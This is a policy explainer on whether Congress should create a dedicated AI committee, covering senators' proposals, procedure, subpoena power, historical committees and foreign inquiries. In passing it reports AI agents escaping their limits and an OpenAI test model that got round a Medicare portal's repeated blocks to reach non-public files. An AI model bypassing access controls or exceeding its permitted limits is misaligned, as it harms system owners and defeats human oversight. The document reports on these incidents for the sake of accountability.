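The way the Boeing law passed is encouraging, however. In 2020 Republicans controlled the Senate, Donald Trump was president, and Democratic staff had written the House report. Congress still put the new rules into a large spending bill, which Trump signed. In 2027 he may be more likely to sign a bill requiring AI developers to report dangerous test results to the government, as Boeing must now report to the FAA, than a bill to reorganize the industry.

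## Who wants a congressional committee on AI, and who opposes it?

At least four Democratic senators want Congress to set up a committee devoted to AI, and House Democrats have discussed creating one of their own. Of the four senators, only Ruben Gallego of Arizona has clearly asked for the committee to have subpoena power. The main opponents are people who run existing committees or will do so from January. They want to protect their committees' jurisdiction, but they also have a reasonable case that Congress doesn't need another panel. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, and Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate majority, haven't committed to the idea.

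### What Congress has tried so far

Since 2023 Congress has set up several groups to study AI, but none of them could compel a company to do anything.

In the Senate, Schumer and three colleagues, one Democrat and two Republicans, organized nine closed AI Insight Forums in 2023. Executives attended at Schumer's invitation and didn't testify under oath. The following May, the four senators published the Senate AI Working Group's roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It encouraged Congress to reach at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defense, and left most of the legislation to existing committees. Hickok and Rotenberg, who objected to the forums' secrecy from the start, note that bills on deceptive election content, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed while Schumer was majority leader, despite bipartisan support.

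The House set up an AI task force in February 2024, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, with 24 members split evenly between the parties. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* (2024) said the task force would write a report but no legislation. It published the report that December, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, about two weeks before that Congress ended. A month later the House still hadn't renewed the task force, according to Axios' *Key House tech panels take shape* (2025), and it doesn't appear to have done so since.

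In December 2025, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries launched a commission of House Democrats on AI and "the innovation economy." The Office of Representative Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025) says the commission would meet throughout 2026 and work with industry and the existing committees to develop expertise. As a party commission, it has no more authority over companies than any other informal group of members.

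The newest group is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, formed in November 2026 and led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. According to Lau and colleagues, if an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to ask its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies why. That could give Congress a quick first account of an incident. But in a case like the Hugging Face attack, the contacts who know most would work for the company under scrutiny and could decline to talk.

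### What the proposals say

The senators' proposals are short and leave most of the design open. Senator Ruben Gallego's is the most specific. On 9 September, as Jacob Coxon's warning about Anthropic and OpenAI spread, Gallego asked Schumer and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, to create a Senate select committee at the start of the next Congress. His office's announcement, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, says the committee should have bipartisan membership and leadership, hold subpoena power, and recommend legislation. It doesn't mention a budget, staff size or end date.

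Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request on 24 September. He wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and listed national security, biotechnology, energy, financial markets and several other fields that different committees oversee. He argued that task forces and caucuses had helped members learn about AI but couldn't build up expertise or sustain an inquiry. He took the researchers' warnings seriously but said Congress shouldn't assume every prediction was correct.

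Luján's committee would coordinate the Senate's work on AI, hold hearings, bring in technical experts and recommend policy. His letter doesn't specify the committee's membership or detailed jurisdiction, and neither Keith nor MeriTalk mentions subpoena power in describing it.

During the contest for Senate Democratic leader, John Hickenlooper of Colorado (2026) wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen on 19 November, suggesting they consider a select committee with "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep up with AI. He didn't specify which powers or how much money. He expected the committee to complement other committees and to help position Democrats as the party that Americans trust. A Republican could read this as a plan for a campaign platform, particularly since the letter doesn't say the committee should be bipartisan.

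Van Hollen, who was running against Schumer, replied on 22 November that he wanted a bipartisan joint committee of the House and Senate. Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026) reports that the committee would hear from a range of experts and help develop legislation. Existing committees would keep their power over bills, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Van Hollen promised to pursue basic safety legislation within his first 100 days, without waiting for the new committee. He also wanted to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment.

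Outside Congress, the liberal think tank Center for American Progress also argues for a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, because of the dangers of using AI to automate AI research.

House Democrats haven't published a proposal, but Lieu and Bill Foster met Jeffries around the start of September to discuss a select committee, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. Obernolte, a Republican, said in February 2025 that he was pushing for a House select committee on AI, according to Axios' *What we're hearing Obernolte on AI approps and more* (2025).

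| | Gallego | Luján | Hickenlooper | Van Hollen | House Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Senate select committee | Senate select committee | Senate select committee | Joint committee | House select committee |
| Subpoena power | Yes | Not mentioned in reports | "Power," not defined | Not mentioned in reports | No public text |
| Power over bills | Would recommend legislation | Would recommend policy | Not specified | Would help develop bills; other committees keep their powers | No public text |
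| Staff | Not specified | Technical experts, number not given | "Resources," not defined | Outside experts; staff not specified | No public text |
| Membership | Bipartisan, with bipartisan leadership | Bipartisan, otherwise open | Not specified | Bipartisan, from both chambers | No public text |
| End date | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No public text |

### The case against a new committee

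Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs Senate Commerce until January, said that a plan to take AI out of his committee and others "makes no sense," according to an AP story published by WFTV. His objection doesn't quite apply to the proposals from Luján, Hickenlooper and Van Hollen, who all say their committees would complement the existing ones. A stronger argument for Cruz would be that the existing committees already have the powers they need and are using them.

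Members are already working on several AI bills, including the FRONTIER Act, without a new committee. Maria Cantwell, the likely next chair of Senate Commerce, published six principles for governing AI in October, including continuous testing and reports of serious failures. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar hope to advance a bill she is writing on nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible. The bill would require developers to test their models with government experts.

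Existing committees also have investigations planned. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects dozens of promises from members, including one from Jim Himes that the House Intelligence Committee will keep pursuing Nvidia next year. House Oversight can subpoena an AI company on any subject. If a select committee asked the same company for the same records, the company could answer the less demanding request and use it as an excuse to delay the other.

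A new panel could also delay legislation. The House task force took ten months to write its report. If Congress created a select committee in January 2027 and it took as long, its recommendations would arrive that November, a year before the presidential election. Until then, any company or member who disliked a bill could ask Congress to wait for the committee's findings. Hindustan Times notes that earlier working groups and new committees on AI didn't get bills past basic proposals and roadmaps.

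According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a select committee to protect their jurisdictions. Committee leaders raised the same objection under Republicans. In 2025 Obernolte complained that they thought he wanted to "steal their jurisdiction away," which he denied. Chairs have an obvious interest in keeping their power, but they may still be right about the delay.

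Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is in line to chair Senate Finance, wants to "see the specifics" of a committee and know which topics it would cover. That's a fair request, since the letters give few details. Bernie Sanders, another incoming chair, didn't endorse the idea either, but said AI must be a priority however Democrats approach it.

The opponents' case has two weaknesses. First, the existing committees have had sole responsibility for AI so far, and after the Hugging Face attack they sent letters, held one hearing and, as far as anyone knows, issued no subpoena to OpenAI. Second, although Democrats can blame Republican chairs for some of that, the incoming chairs will have many other things to investigate. Robert Garcia, for example, plans to look into the Epstein files, the Trump family's wealth and immigration enforcement.

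The risk of delay also depends on what the new committee does. If it only investigates, Energy and Commerce can keep working on the FRONTIER Act. But it would then have much the same powers as House Oversight, so its supporters need to explain what it would do better. The most convincing answer is probably that it could have several technically trained staff work only on AI for two years.

### How Congress would create a committee

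The House could create a select committee quickly because that takes only a resolution passed by a simple majority. Democrats will have at least 259 seats, so if every member votes, 41 Democrats could oppose the resolution and it would still get the 218 votes it needs without any Republicans. Democrats could include the committee in the rules package the House adopts when it opens on 3 January, or pass a separate resolution later.

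Opponents could filibuster the resolution in the Senate, as they could a vote to sue a company, so Democrats would probably need four Republican votes. The Senate could skip the vote by unanimous consent, but a single senator could block that.

Both chambers have to approve a joint committee. They can create one by concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president but which senators can filibuster. If they used a statute instead, President Trump could veto it.

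| Body | House vote | Senate vote | President's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| House select committee | Majority | None | No |
| Senate select committee | None | Majority, after 60 votes to end debate if senators filibuster | No |
| Joint committee, by concurrent resolution | Majority | Same as for a Senate select committee | No |
| Joint committee, by statute | Majority | Same as for a Senate select committee | Yes, unless Congress overrides a veto |
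| New standing committee in the House | Majority, to change House rules | None | No |
| New standing committee in the Senate | None | Majority, after two thirds of those voting agree to end debate on a rules change | No |

An existing committee could also set up a subcommittee on AI without a vote of the full chamber, although House rules limit how many subcommittees it may have. The House Judiciary Committee already has one with AI in its name, but it mainly deals with courts, copyright and patents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). A new subcommittee of House Oversight or Senate Commerce could issue subpoenas under its chamber's existing rules. Its chair would also have less reason to fight the parent committee over jurisdiction, but the subcommittee could get less money and attention than a select committee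 would.

### What would let it compel an AI company

A new committee's power to compel OpenAI to hand over its logs would depend mostly on the resolution that created the committee. The resolution would have to grant subpoena power and specify who could use it.

Gallego wants the committee to have both subpoena power and bipartisan leadership, and these goals are in tension. Either party could block a subpoena to protect a company if the committee had equal numbers from each party and needed a majority to issue one, or if the Democratic and Republican leaders both had to sign. A company would find it harder to dismiss a subpoena issued under these rules as partisan. But Democrats need Republican votes to create a Senate committee, so Republicans would be in a good position to insist on such a veto. A House select committee could have a chair who issues subpoenas alone.

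The resolution should also define the committee's subject carefully, because a company could challenge a subpoena that went beyond it. A mandate to study AI's effects on workers wouldn't clearly cover records of a failed safety test, so the resolution should say that the committee may investigate how private companies train, test, secure and release AI models, and how they use them internally.

But a mandate can also be too broad to be useful. Gallego wants hearings on national security, jobs, children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections, critical infrastructure, energy and how the United States can keep its lead in AI. A committee could spend two years covering these topics without looking closely at how any one developer tests its models.

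Power over bills is less important for compelling evidence. In a 2021 dispute over records requested by the January 6 committee, the D.C. Circuit accepted that a committee that can only recommend laws can still have the legislative purpose it needs to demand evidence. Creating an AI committee without power over bills would also reassure the chairs of existing committees, but it would then depend on them to act on its findings.

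The committee would also need authority to take depositions, which the House could grant in January when it decides whether to renew that authority for its standing committees.

If a company defied a subpoena from Van Hollen's joint committee, the Senate might not be able to sue under the 1978 law it used against Backpage. That law lets the Senate sue for documents, but it defines a committee as a standing, select or special committee "of the Senate." Congress could fix this by statute, or a Senate committee could issue a parallel subpoena. The criminal contempt statute does cover joint committees that the two chambers create by joint or concurrent resolution.

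The committee's leverage also depends on how long it lasts. A House select committee would end with the Congress in January 2029 unless the next House renewed it, and a company might try to wait it out. A Senate committee could last longer. None of the senators' proposals, as reported, addresses how long the committee would last.

### Who should lead it

Advocacy groups have argued over who should lead congressional AI panels since Jeffries announced his commission in December 2025. He chose Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee to lead it, with Lofgren and Frank Pallone as additional co-chairs. The same day, Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) criticized their ties to the industry. A month later, Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported that advocacy groups had sent Jeffries a letter with the same complaint.

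After the midterms, a larger coalition turned to the committee chairs. Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, reports that more than 50 groups, led by Demand Progress, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and The Tech Oversight Project, wrote to both leaders two days after the election. They asked them to choose only chairs who would do three things:

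- support binding rules for AI companies over voluntary promises
- oppose federal laws that override stronger state protections
- refuse money from the industry's super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections

The groups singled out the super PAC Leading the Future, which they accuse of spending millions to defeat regulation. Neither Schumer nor Jeffries had commented when Bolden's article appeared.

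Their concern is reasonable, since a chair who relies on the industry's money may go easy on it. Even a fair chair would have trouble convincing the public that a mild report was honest.

The first two conditions have little to do with independence because they test whether a chair agrees with the groups about policy. Such a chair might write the laws the groups want, but an investigator should be willing to find that a voluntary safeguard worked. The money also comes from opposing sides. Hindustan Times reports that AI companies disagree about regulation and that the industry's political groups have sometimes canceled out each other's spending. It also reports that nonprofits that warn about AI have some ties to Anthropic staff. If Democrats barred chairs with support from only one side of the industry, Republicans could easily complain.

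A strict test could also exclude members who know the technology or the industry well, such as Lieu and Lofgren, who helped lead the commission that the groups criticized. The leaders could instead require a chair to disclose all contributions from AI companies and their executives, and to refuse new ones while the committee is investigating. That would leave more candidates than the groups' conditions would, though it would do nothing about past donations.

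House rules let the Speaker appoint a select committee's members, so the Speaker would have more personal say in choosing its chair than in choosing a standing committee's, and Jeffries would get most of the credit or blame for the choice.

### Where Jeffries and Schumer stand

In October Jeffries declined to rule out a select committee, but he hasn't publicly committed to one since. He now has to weigh the idea against the wishes of the incoming chairs. They will run the committees that write his party's bills, so he has good reason to avoid a fight with them in his first weeks as Speaker.

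Schumer hasn't said whether he wants an AI committee. Before the leadership vote, his spokeswoman said he was working with incoming committee chairs on an "ambitious AI agenda" for January. This doesn't rule out a new committee, but those chairs would have to share jurisdiction over AI with it. Senate Democrats re-elected him on 1 December, and Van Hollen, the only candidate who had promised an AI committee, lost.

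A committee is therefore more likely in the House. Jeffries doesn't need support from Schumer, any Republican or the president to create it, and if he leaves it out of the opening-day rules, the House can still vote on it at any time in the next two years.

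## How did earlier dedicated committees perform?

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was the most powerful of the dedicated committees Congress has tried, but it ended up promoting the technology it was supposed to oversee. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, uncovered the most in the shortest time. Two recent House select committees, on climate and on China, had no power over bills, so they needed other committees to turn their ideas into law. Most of the AI committees that senators proposed in 2026 would also lack that power.

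| | Atomic energy | Church Committee | Permanent intelligence committees | Climate | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Senate resolution | Senate resolution and House rules | House resolution | House resolution |
| Power over bills | Exclusive | None | Yes, including yearly spending limits | None | None |
| Subpoena power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff | About 20, plus people on loan from agencies | 150 | Several dozen each | Its own staff | Its own staff, plus people on loan from agencies |
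| Access to secrets | Nuclear data that other committees couldn't see | Intelligence files, after negotiation | Classified files and briefings, with exceptions | No special access | Intelligence related to its subject |
| Lifespan | 1946–1977 | 1975–1976 | Since 1976 (Senate) and 1977 (House) | 2007–2011 | Since 2023 |
| Main results | Rapid growth of nuclear weapons and power | Exposure of illegal spying; permanent oversight | Regular oversight, with serious gaps | Publicity and evidence about the BP oil spill | The 2024 law on TikTok; pressure on Nvidia |

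### The right to be told about nuclear work

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency with five commissioners, to run the country's nuclear program. The same law created a joint committee to oversee the agency. Each chamber supplied nine members, no more than five of them from one party.

The statute required the agency to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The word "currently" mattered because, as the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* explains, the committee insisted on getting information while it could still influence pending decisions. A subpoena, by contrast, usually comes after the event. In the Hugging Face case, members of Congress learned about the May escape of OpenAI's agents only after the July attack.

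In 1954 Congress extended the duty to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy informed to the Defense Department's nuclear work, and told every other agency to answer the committee's questions about nuclear matters. Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, learned how many nuclear weapons the military had and where it kept them only after he joined the committee in 1971, despite having served on the Armed Services Committee for many years.

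Agencies didn't always obey. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1953, withheld some information from the committee, saying that he was also giving President Eisenhower confidential advice. The committee's members fought him bitterly, and in 1958 he declined a second term. The committee's senators held the confirmation hearings for his successor, John McCone, and approved him only after he assured them that he shared the committee's view of how to run the agency.

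### Control over law and expertise

The joint committee also handled every bill that dealt mainly with nuclear energy. It sent the same bill and nearly the same report to both chambers, and its own members settled any differences between the House and Senate versions. Between 1958 and 1977, the two chambers needed formal negotiations over only four of the agency's yearly authorization bills, which set out what the agency could spend money on.

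The committee could also stop some decisions before they took effect. From 1951, the agency had to notify it and wait 30 days before sharing restricted nuclear data with another country. Congress later extended this requirement to other kinds of decisions, including some long-term electricity contracts. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overturn an executive decision without passing a law, so a new committee couldn't have this power in the same form.

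The committee took years to use all this authority. According to a 1961 study by Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, which the Congressional Research Service draws on heavily, the committee was fairly passive until late 1949 and did not really make policy until the mid-1950s. A committee with less determined members might have achieved much less under the same statute.

The joint committee's expertise came partly from its unusually large staff. Most standing committees at the time could employ four professionals and six clerks, but the joint committee averaged about 20 staff, set their pay, and borrowed others from the agencies. Its members also had time to learn the subject. They could serve indefinitely and didn't have to give up a seat on another committee to join, so few left. Chet Holifield of California was an original member in 1946 and stayed for almost three decades.

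### Why critics called it a "huckster"

Almost all the committee's members wanted to expand nuclear energy. They pushed a cautious agency to build more weapons and reactors, and from 1957 they used authorization bills to start projects that the president opposed. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, named after two members, limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. Green and Rosenthal thought the country would have spent substantially less on nuclear technology and made less progress if ordinary committees had handled the subject.

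The committee's control of information made it hard for anyone else in Congress to object. Other members had little access to the secret data and often little interest in it. They usually saw one bill, after the committee and the agency had settled the main questions in private. Even Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 that he sometimes couldn't tell which decisions were the committee's and which were the agency's. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear submarine program, had so much influence over the committee that it shocked Symington.

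This arrangement suited a weapons program better than a civilian industry. As power companies built more reactors, people living nearby wanted to know whether the reactors were safe, but both the Atomic Energy Commission and the committee had spent years encouraging construction. In 1974 Congress passed a bill requiring the committee's members to report formally to their chambers each year, according to a letter from the commission. Congress also abolished the commission that year and gave regulation of nuclear power to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

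In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a "huckster for the nuclear power industry." House Democrats stripped the committee of most of its power in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August.

The committee supported nuclear power before there was much of an industry to influence it. That isn't quite "capture", which usually means that an industry has won over the officials who are supposed to control it. The members didn't need campaign money to persuade them, so a rule against donations, like the one advocacy groups want for AI chairs, would have done little to fix the problem.

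### Could Congress copy it for AI?

The government had started the nuclear program during the Second World War, and the 1946 act made it the owner of all material that could fuel a bomb or a reactor. Most of the information the committee wanted was therefore in government files. Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954, but the companies still needed a federal license, and the agency could demand information before granting one.

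The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has no comparable files. If Congress required the center to keep a committee fully informed, the committee would learn only what developers had chosen to show the center. A useful duty to inform would have to bind the developers, which a resolution creating a committee can't do. The Congressional Research Service cites an analyst who thought that even the Atomic Energy Commission might have ignored the duty if it hadn't been in a statute.

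Congress would also have less leverage over a company than it had over the agency. It doesn't set OpenAI's budget, and the Senate doesn't confirm Sam Altman. It can threaten to pass a law that OpenAI dislikes, but that threat is much harder to carry out.

An AI committee would also face more competition within Congress than the atomic energy committee did in the 1950s. Few members then wanted to spend their time on reactors, but AI affects schools, hospitals, elections and most jobs, so other committees would not agree to leave the whole subject to one panel. This would weaken the AI committee, but it would also let members who disagreed with it take their concerns to other committees.

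A dedicated AI committee could still end up promoting the industry it oversees, and senators' plans already include some promotion. Ruben Gallego's list of topics for a select committee includes how the United States can keep its lead in AI. A committee with that job would find it awkward to recommend delaying an American model, even for a good reason. Congress could reduce the risk by leaving research funding and competitiveness to the existing committees and letting House Oversight see any records the AI committee obtains.

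Congress could also limit how long members serve, though they would then leave just as they had learned the subject. The Senate originally limited members of its intelligence committee to eight years, but removed the limit in 2004 so that they could build more experience.

Congress can have a right to information without a special committee, however. When it abolished the joint committee, it transferred the right to be informed to whichever committees had jurisdiction over nuclear energy. More than 40 years later, the U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees* (2020) still required the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep those committees informed. Doing the same for AI would avoid a fight over jurisdiction, though each committee would still need people who understood the reports.

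### The Church Committee

Senator Mike Mansfield, a Montana Democrat, had long wanted a joint committee on intelligence modeled on the atomic energy committee, according to the CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*. Congress instead left intelligence oversight to small groups of senior members who asked few questions. Senator Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, later said that "the watchdog committee never really watched the dog," according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*.

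In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed that the CIA had spied illegally on thousands of Americans. The next month the Senate voted overwhelmingly to create an 11-member select committee under Senator Frank Church. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) reports that the committee hired 150 staff and interviewed 800 witnesses in 16 months. The committee found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and opened Americans' mail, and that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King Jr.'s reputation.

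All 14 of the Church Committee's reports had support from both parties. Some Democrats complained that Church conceded too much to Republicans to win that support. But the White House couldn't easily dismiss the findings as a Democratic attack on a Republican president, and two important reforms followed. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and in 1978 Congress passed a law requiring court orders for much of the government's spying inside the United States.

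Two versions of the Senate's history page about the committee give different impressions of how President Ford's administration behaved. The newer one mentions a pledge of cooperation early in 1975, while the older one describes immediate resistance. Both are probably accurate, since an administration can promise to help and then argue over each document.

This is the most encouraging precedent for an AI investigation because the agencies were at least as secretive as any AI developer and the staff had to learn a technical subject quickly. But the staff were investigating the past actions of government employees, often over many years, and the agencies had kept files on those actions. The committee also had leverage because Congress controlled the agencies' budgets. An AI committee could copy the staff size and the deadline more easily than that leverage.

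The deadline may also have helped, because the committee's members didn't have to stay on good terms with the CIA for the next 20 years. A permanent AI committee, by contrast, would need briefings from the same few companies every year.

### What the intelligence committees don't get to see

The rules of the permanent intelligence committees repeat the phrase "fully and currently informed," and a later statute requires the president and the agencies to keep the committees so informed. The committees mostly meet in secure rooms, employ staff with security clearances and keep classified papers under guard. They also write the yearly bill that authorizes intelligence spending, so an agency, unlike OpenAI, risks losing funding if it hides something from them.

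Yet in 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional." The wording that had made the atomic energy committee so powerful evidently wasn't enough to make intelligence oversight work. The Congressional Research Service asked whether the intelligence committees were failing to use their power properly or whether the wording no longer had the same force.

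One reason is that members can't easily ask for records of a program they don't know exists. The law also lets the president limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. Members who do receive secret information can't ask an outside expert or a reporter whether it's true.

In 2003, the White House briefed a few members of Congress, including Senator Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, on a warrantless surveillance program. The rules of the briefing didn't allow Rockefeller to consult his staff. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't evaluate the program without their help.

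Even investigators who get access to records may depend on the agency that holds them. Senate staff who examined the CIA's treatment of prisoners had to read more than six million pages at a CIA site, on a computer network that the agency had set up. Their chairwoman, Dianne Feinstein, said that hundreds of documents later disappeared from the network. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly entered the part of the network reserved for the Senate. A committee that agrees to read OpenAI's logs on an isolated computer should therefore own that computer.

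A committee can disclose a company's secrets more easily than the government's. An intelligence committee that wants to publish classified material must first give the president a chance to object, and the full chamber may then have to decide. A committee with an AI company's records can usually decide for itself whether to publish them. It can also show them to independent researchers who agree to keep them confidential, an option Rockefeller did not have.

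### The climate committee and BP

In March 2007 the House created the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming. Under *H. Res. 202*, the Speaker appointed its 15 members, six of them on the minority leader's recommendation. Its mandate, quoted on the committee's archived *About Us* page, let it investigate and make recommendations but not act on any bill.

Ed Markey, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, used a subpoena to get documents from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Supreme Court had told the agency to decide whether greenhouse gases from cars endangered the public, and staff had finished a proposal that the agency wouldn't release. The committee approved the subpoena 12–0 in April 2008, according to its *Anniversary Gift* (2008). Two months later it got access to the documents through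 a deal with the White House. Markey could then say that the notice the EPA published that summer was much weaker than an earlier draft, but he couldn't make the agency change it. The EPA reached its decision in December 2009, under a new president.

The committee held 80 hearings and briefings in four years. Its *Final Staff Report for the 111th Congress* (2011) claims that the committee played a substantial part in several energy laws, including the $90 billion for clean energy in the 2009 stimulus. That claim is hard to check because Markey and other members also sat on the committees that wrote energy bills, and they might have promoted the same ideas without a select committee. The most ambitious climate bill passed the House in June 2009 but not the Senate.

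Its investigation of BP, a private company, is the most useful for comparison with AI. In April 2010 an explosion on a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started the largest oil spill in U.S. history. BP said about 1,000 barrels a day were leaking. Markey's investigators, working with an Energy and Commerce subcommittee, obtained BP documents from 27 April that gave a best guess of 5,758 barrels a day and a possible figure of around 14,000. In a private briefing on 4 May, BP officials admitted that the worst case was 60,000. Government scientists later estimated that the leak had started at 62,000.

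Markey also pressed BP to release live video from the seabed, and the committee put it online on 19 May. He gave video of the leak to outside scientists, who could interpret it without BP's engineers and warned that much more oil might be escaping than BP had said. Agent logs could likewise let outside experts check a developer's claims in an AI investigation.

The investigators also found, just by comparing documents, that five oil companies' emergency plans for the Gulf were about 90% identical. Three companies besides BP had copied references to protecting walruses, which haven't lived in the Gulf for three million years. A committee could compare AI developers' emergency plans in the same way without needing engineers.

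This is the committee's own account. BP also had strong reasons to give way, because anyone could see the oil and the government was deciding how much BP would have to pay.

After winning the House in November 2010, Republicans decided not to keep the committee. It closed in January 2011.

### The China committee

Republicans created a select committee of their own when they next took over the House, in January 2023. It covers competition with the Chinese Communist Party, including technology, intellectual property and research security. The founding resolution, *H. Res. 11* (2023), gives it the authority of a standing committee, including subpoena power, but no power over bills. It can also study intelligence sources and methods, which the intelligence committee normally handles, and ask any federal agency to lend it staff.

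Congress could limit the delay that opponents of an AI committee fear by setting deadlines, as the resolution did for the China committee. It required the committee to send policy recommendations to the standing committees by the end of 2023, and to forward any legislative proposal within 30 days of adopting it. Reports had to have a public version, with classified details in an annex.

The leaders of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party got one major proposal into law. In March 2024 its Republican chair, Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. Two days later the Energy and Commerce Committee, which, unlike the select committee, had power over the bill, approved it by 50 votes to 0. Congress passed a revised version in April, though President Trump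 repeatedly postponed enforcing it in 2025.

A select committee can influence legislation if the responsible standing committee already agrees with it. Both parties distrusted TikTok's Chinese owner, but a bill to slow down OpenAI or Anthropic would face more resistance, partly from members who worry about falling behind China.

The China committee has also shown that a panel without power over bills can pressure a private company, since its chair was one of the three who threatened Nvidia's Jensen Huang with a subpoena. The committee is the closest existing model for a House committee on AI. The House re-established it in January 2025 with a revised mandate, and it will expire on 3 January 2027 unless the new Democratic majority renews it.

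## How have other legislatures questioned AI developers?

Australia's Parliament has obtained more from OpenAI in public than Congress has, although it cannot in practice compel an American executive to attend. In October 2026 a senior OpenAI executive flew to Sydney, apologized to a parliamentary committee and admitted specific mistakes. British and EU legislators have had more trouble getting technology executives to appear. The strongest powers over AI developers in Europe belong to the European Commission, the EU's executive branch.

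| | Can it summon people? | Can it demand documents? | Penalty for refusing | What it has obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Parliament | Yes, within Australia | Yes, within Australia | Up to six months in jail, or a fine of up to A$25,000 for a company | Public testimony from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| UK House of Commons | Yes, within the UK | Yes, within the UK | In practice, a formal reprimand | Testimony from Facebook's technology chief in 2018, but not from Mark Zuckerberg |
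| European Parliament | No, it can only invite executives | Only from EU bodies and national governments | Loss of lobbying passes | A livestreamed meeting with Zuckerberg in 2018 |
| European Commission | No, it asks in writing | Yes, and it can demand access to models | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | First requests sent in August 2026 |
| New York City Council | Yes, within New York | Yes, within New York | A court order, then contempt of court | Testimony from industry insiders and former employees |

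### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, relaying Reuters, reports that the model was searching the internet for figures on public spending on medicine. When the portal repeatedly blocked it, the model tried other routes and reached both public and non-public files. These held aggregate statistics, and ministers said the model hadn't accessed anyone's individual data.

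OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing past incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox for reporting security flaws. Australia's signals intelligence agency received an alert five days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September and said he had expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman.

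According to OpenAI, someone at the company knew about the Medicare breach by 31 August, when it replied to Representative Casar's question about how often its internal models had exceeded their limits. According to Casar, the reply relied largely on public material, and the breach wasn't yet public. The people who wrote the reply may not have known about the breach, so a committee could usefully ask when they learned of it.

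### Two committees ask for witnesses

Members of two federal inquiries in Australia wanted to hear from AI companies. Both houses voted on 20 August to create the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The opposition proposed the committee and the government agreed to support it, according to Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) in *From patchwork to playbook*. The committee's 12 members, chaired by Labor's Jo Briskey, had a deadline of 30 November. The Senate was running a separate inquiry into AI and data centers, led by Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens, a smaller party.

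Hanson-Young's inquiry wrote to Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, asking them to appear in Canberra on 1 October. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) quotes her saying they "must front up." Neither appeared. *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies objected to the short notice and that Anthropic asked for another date. OpenAI instead sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the joint committee on 6 October. Stan reports that this committee hadn't asked for Altman, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* says he declined to appear.

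Australian parliamentary committees can normally order people in the country to testify or produce documents. The Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 allows the house concerned to punish a refusal with up to six months in jail, or a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company. Neither house appears to have imposed these penalties since the act passed, but senators do mention them. In April 2024, the chair of a Senate inquiry warned the chief executive of Woolworths, a supermarket chain, that he risked jail if he kept avoiding a question about the company's return on equity.

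That warning worked on a man in an Australian hearing room, but it would mean little to Altman in San Francisco. Kwon therefore came because OpenAI chose to send him. A committee could summon a developer's staff in Australia, but they may know very little about how the company trains its models.

### What Kwon conceded

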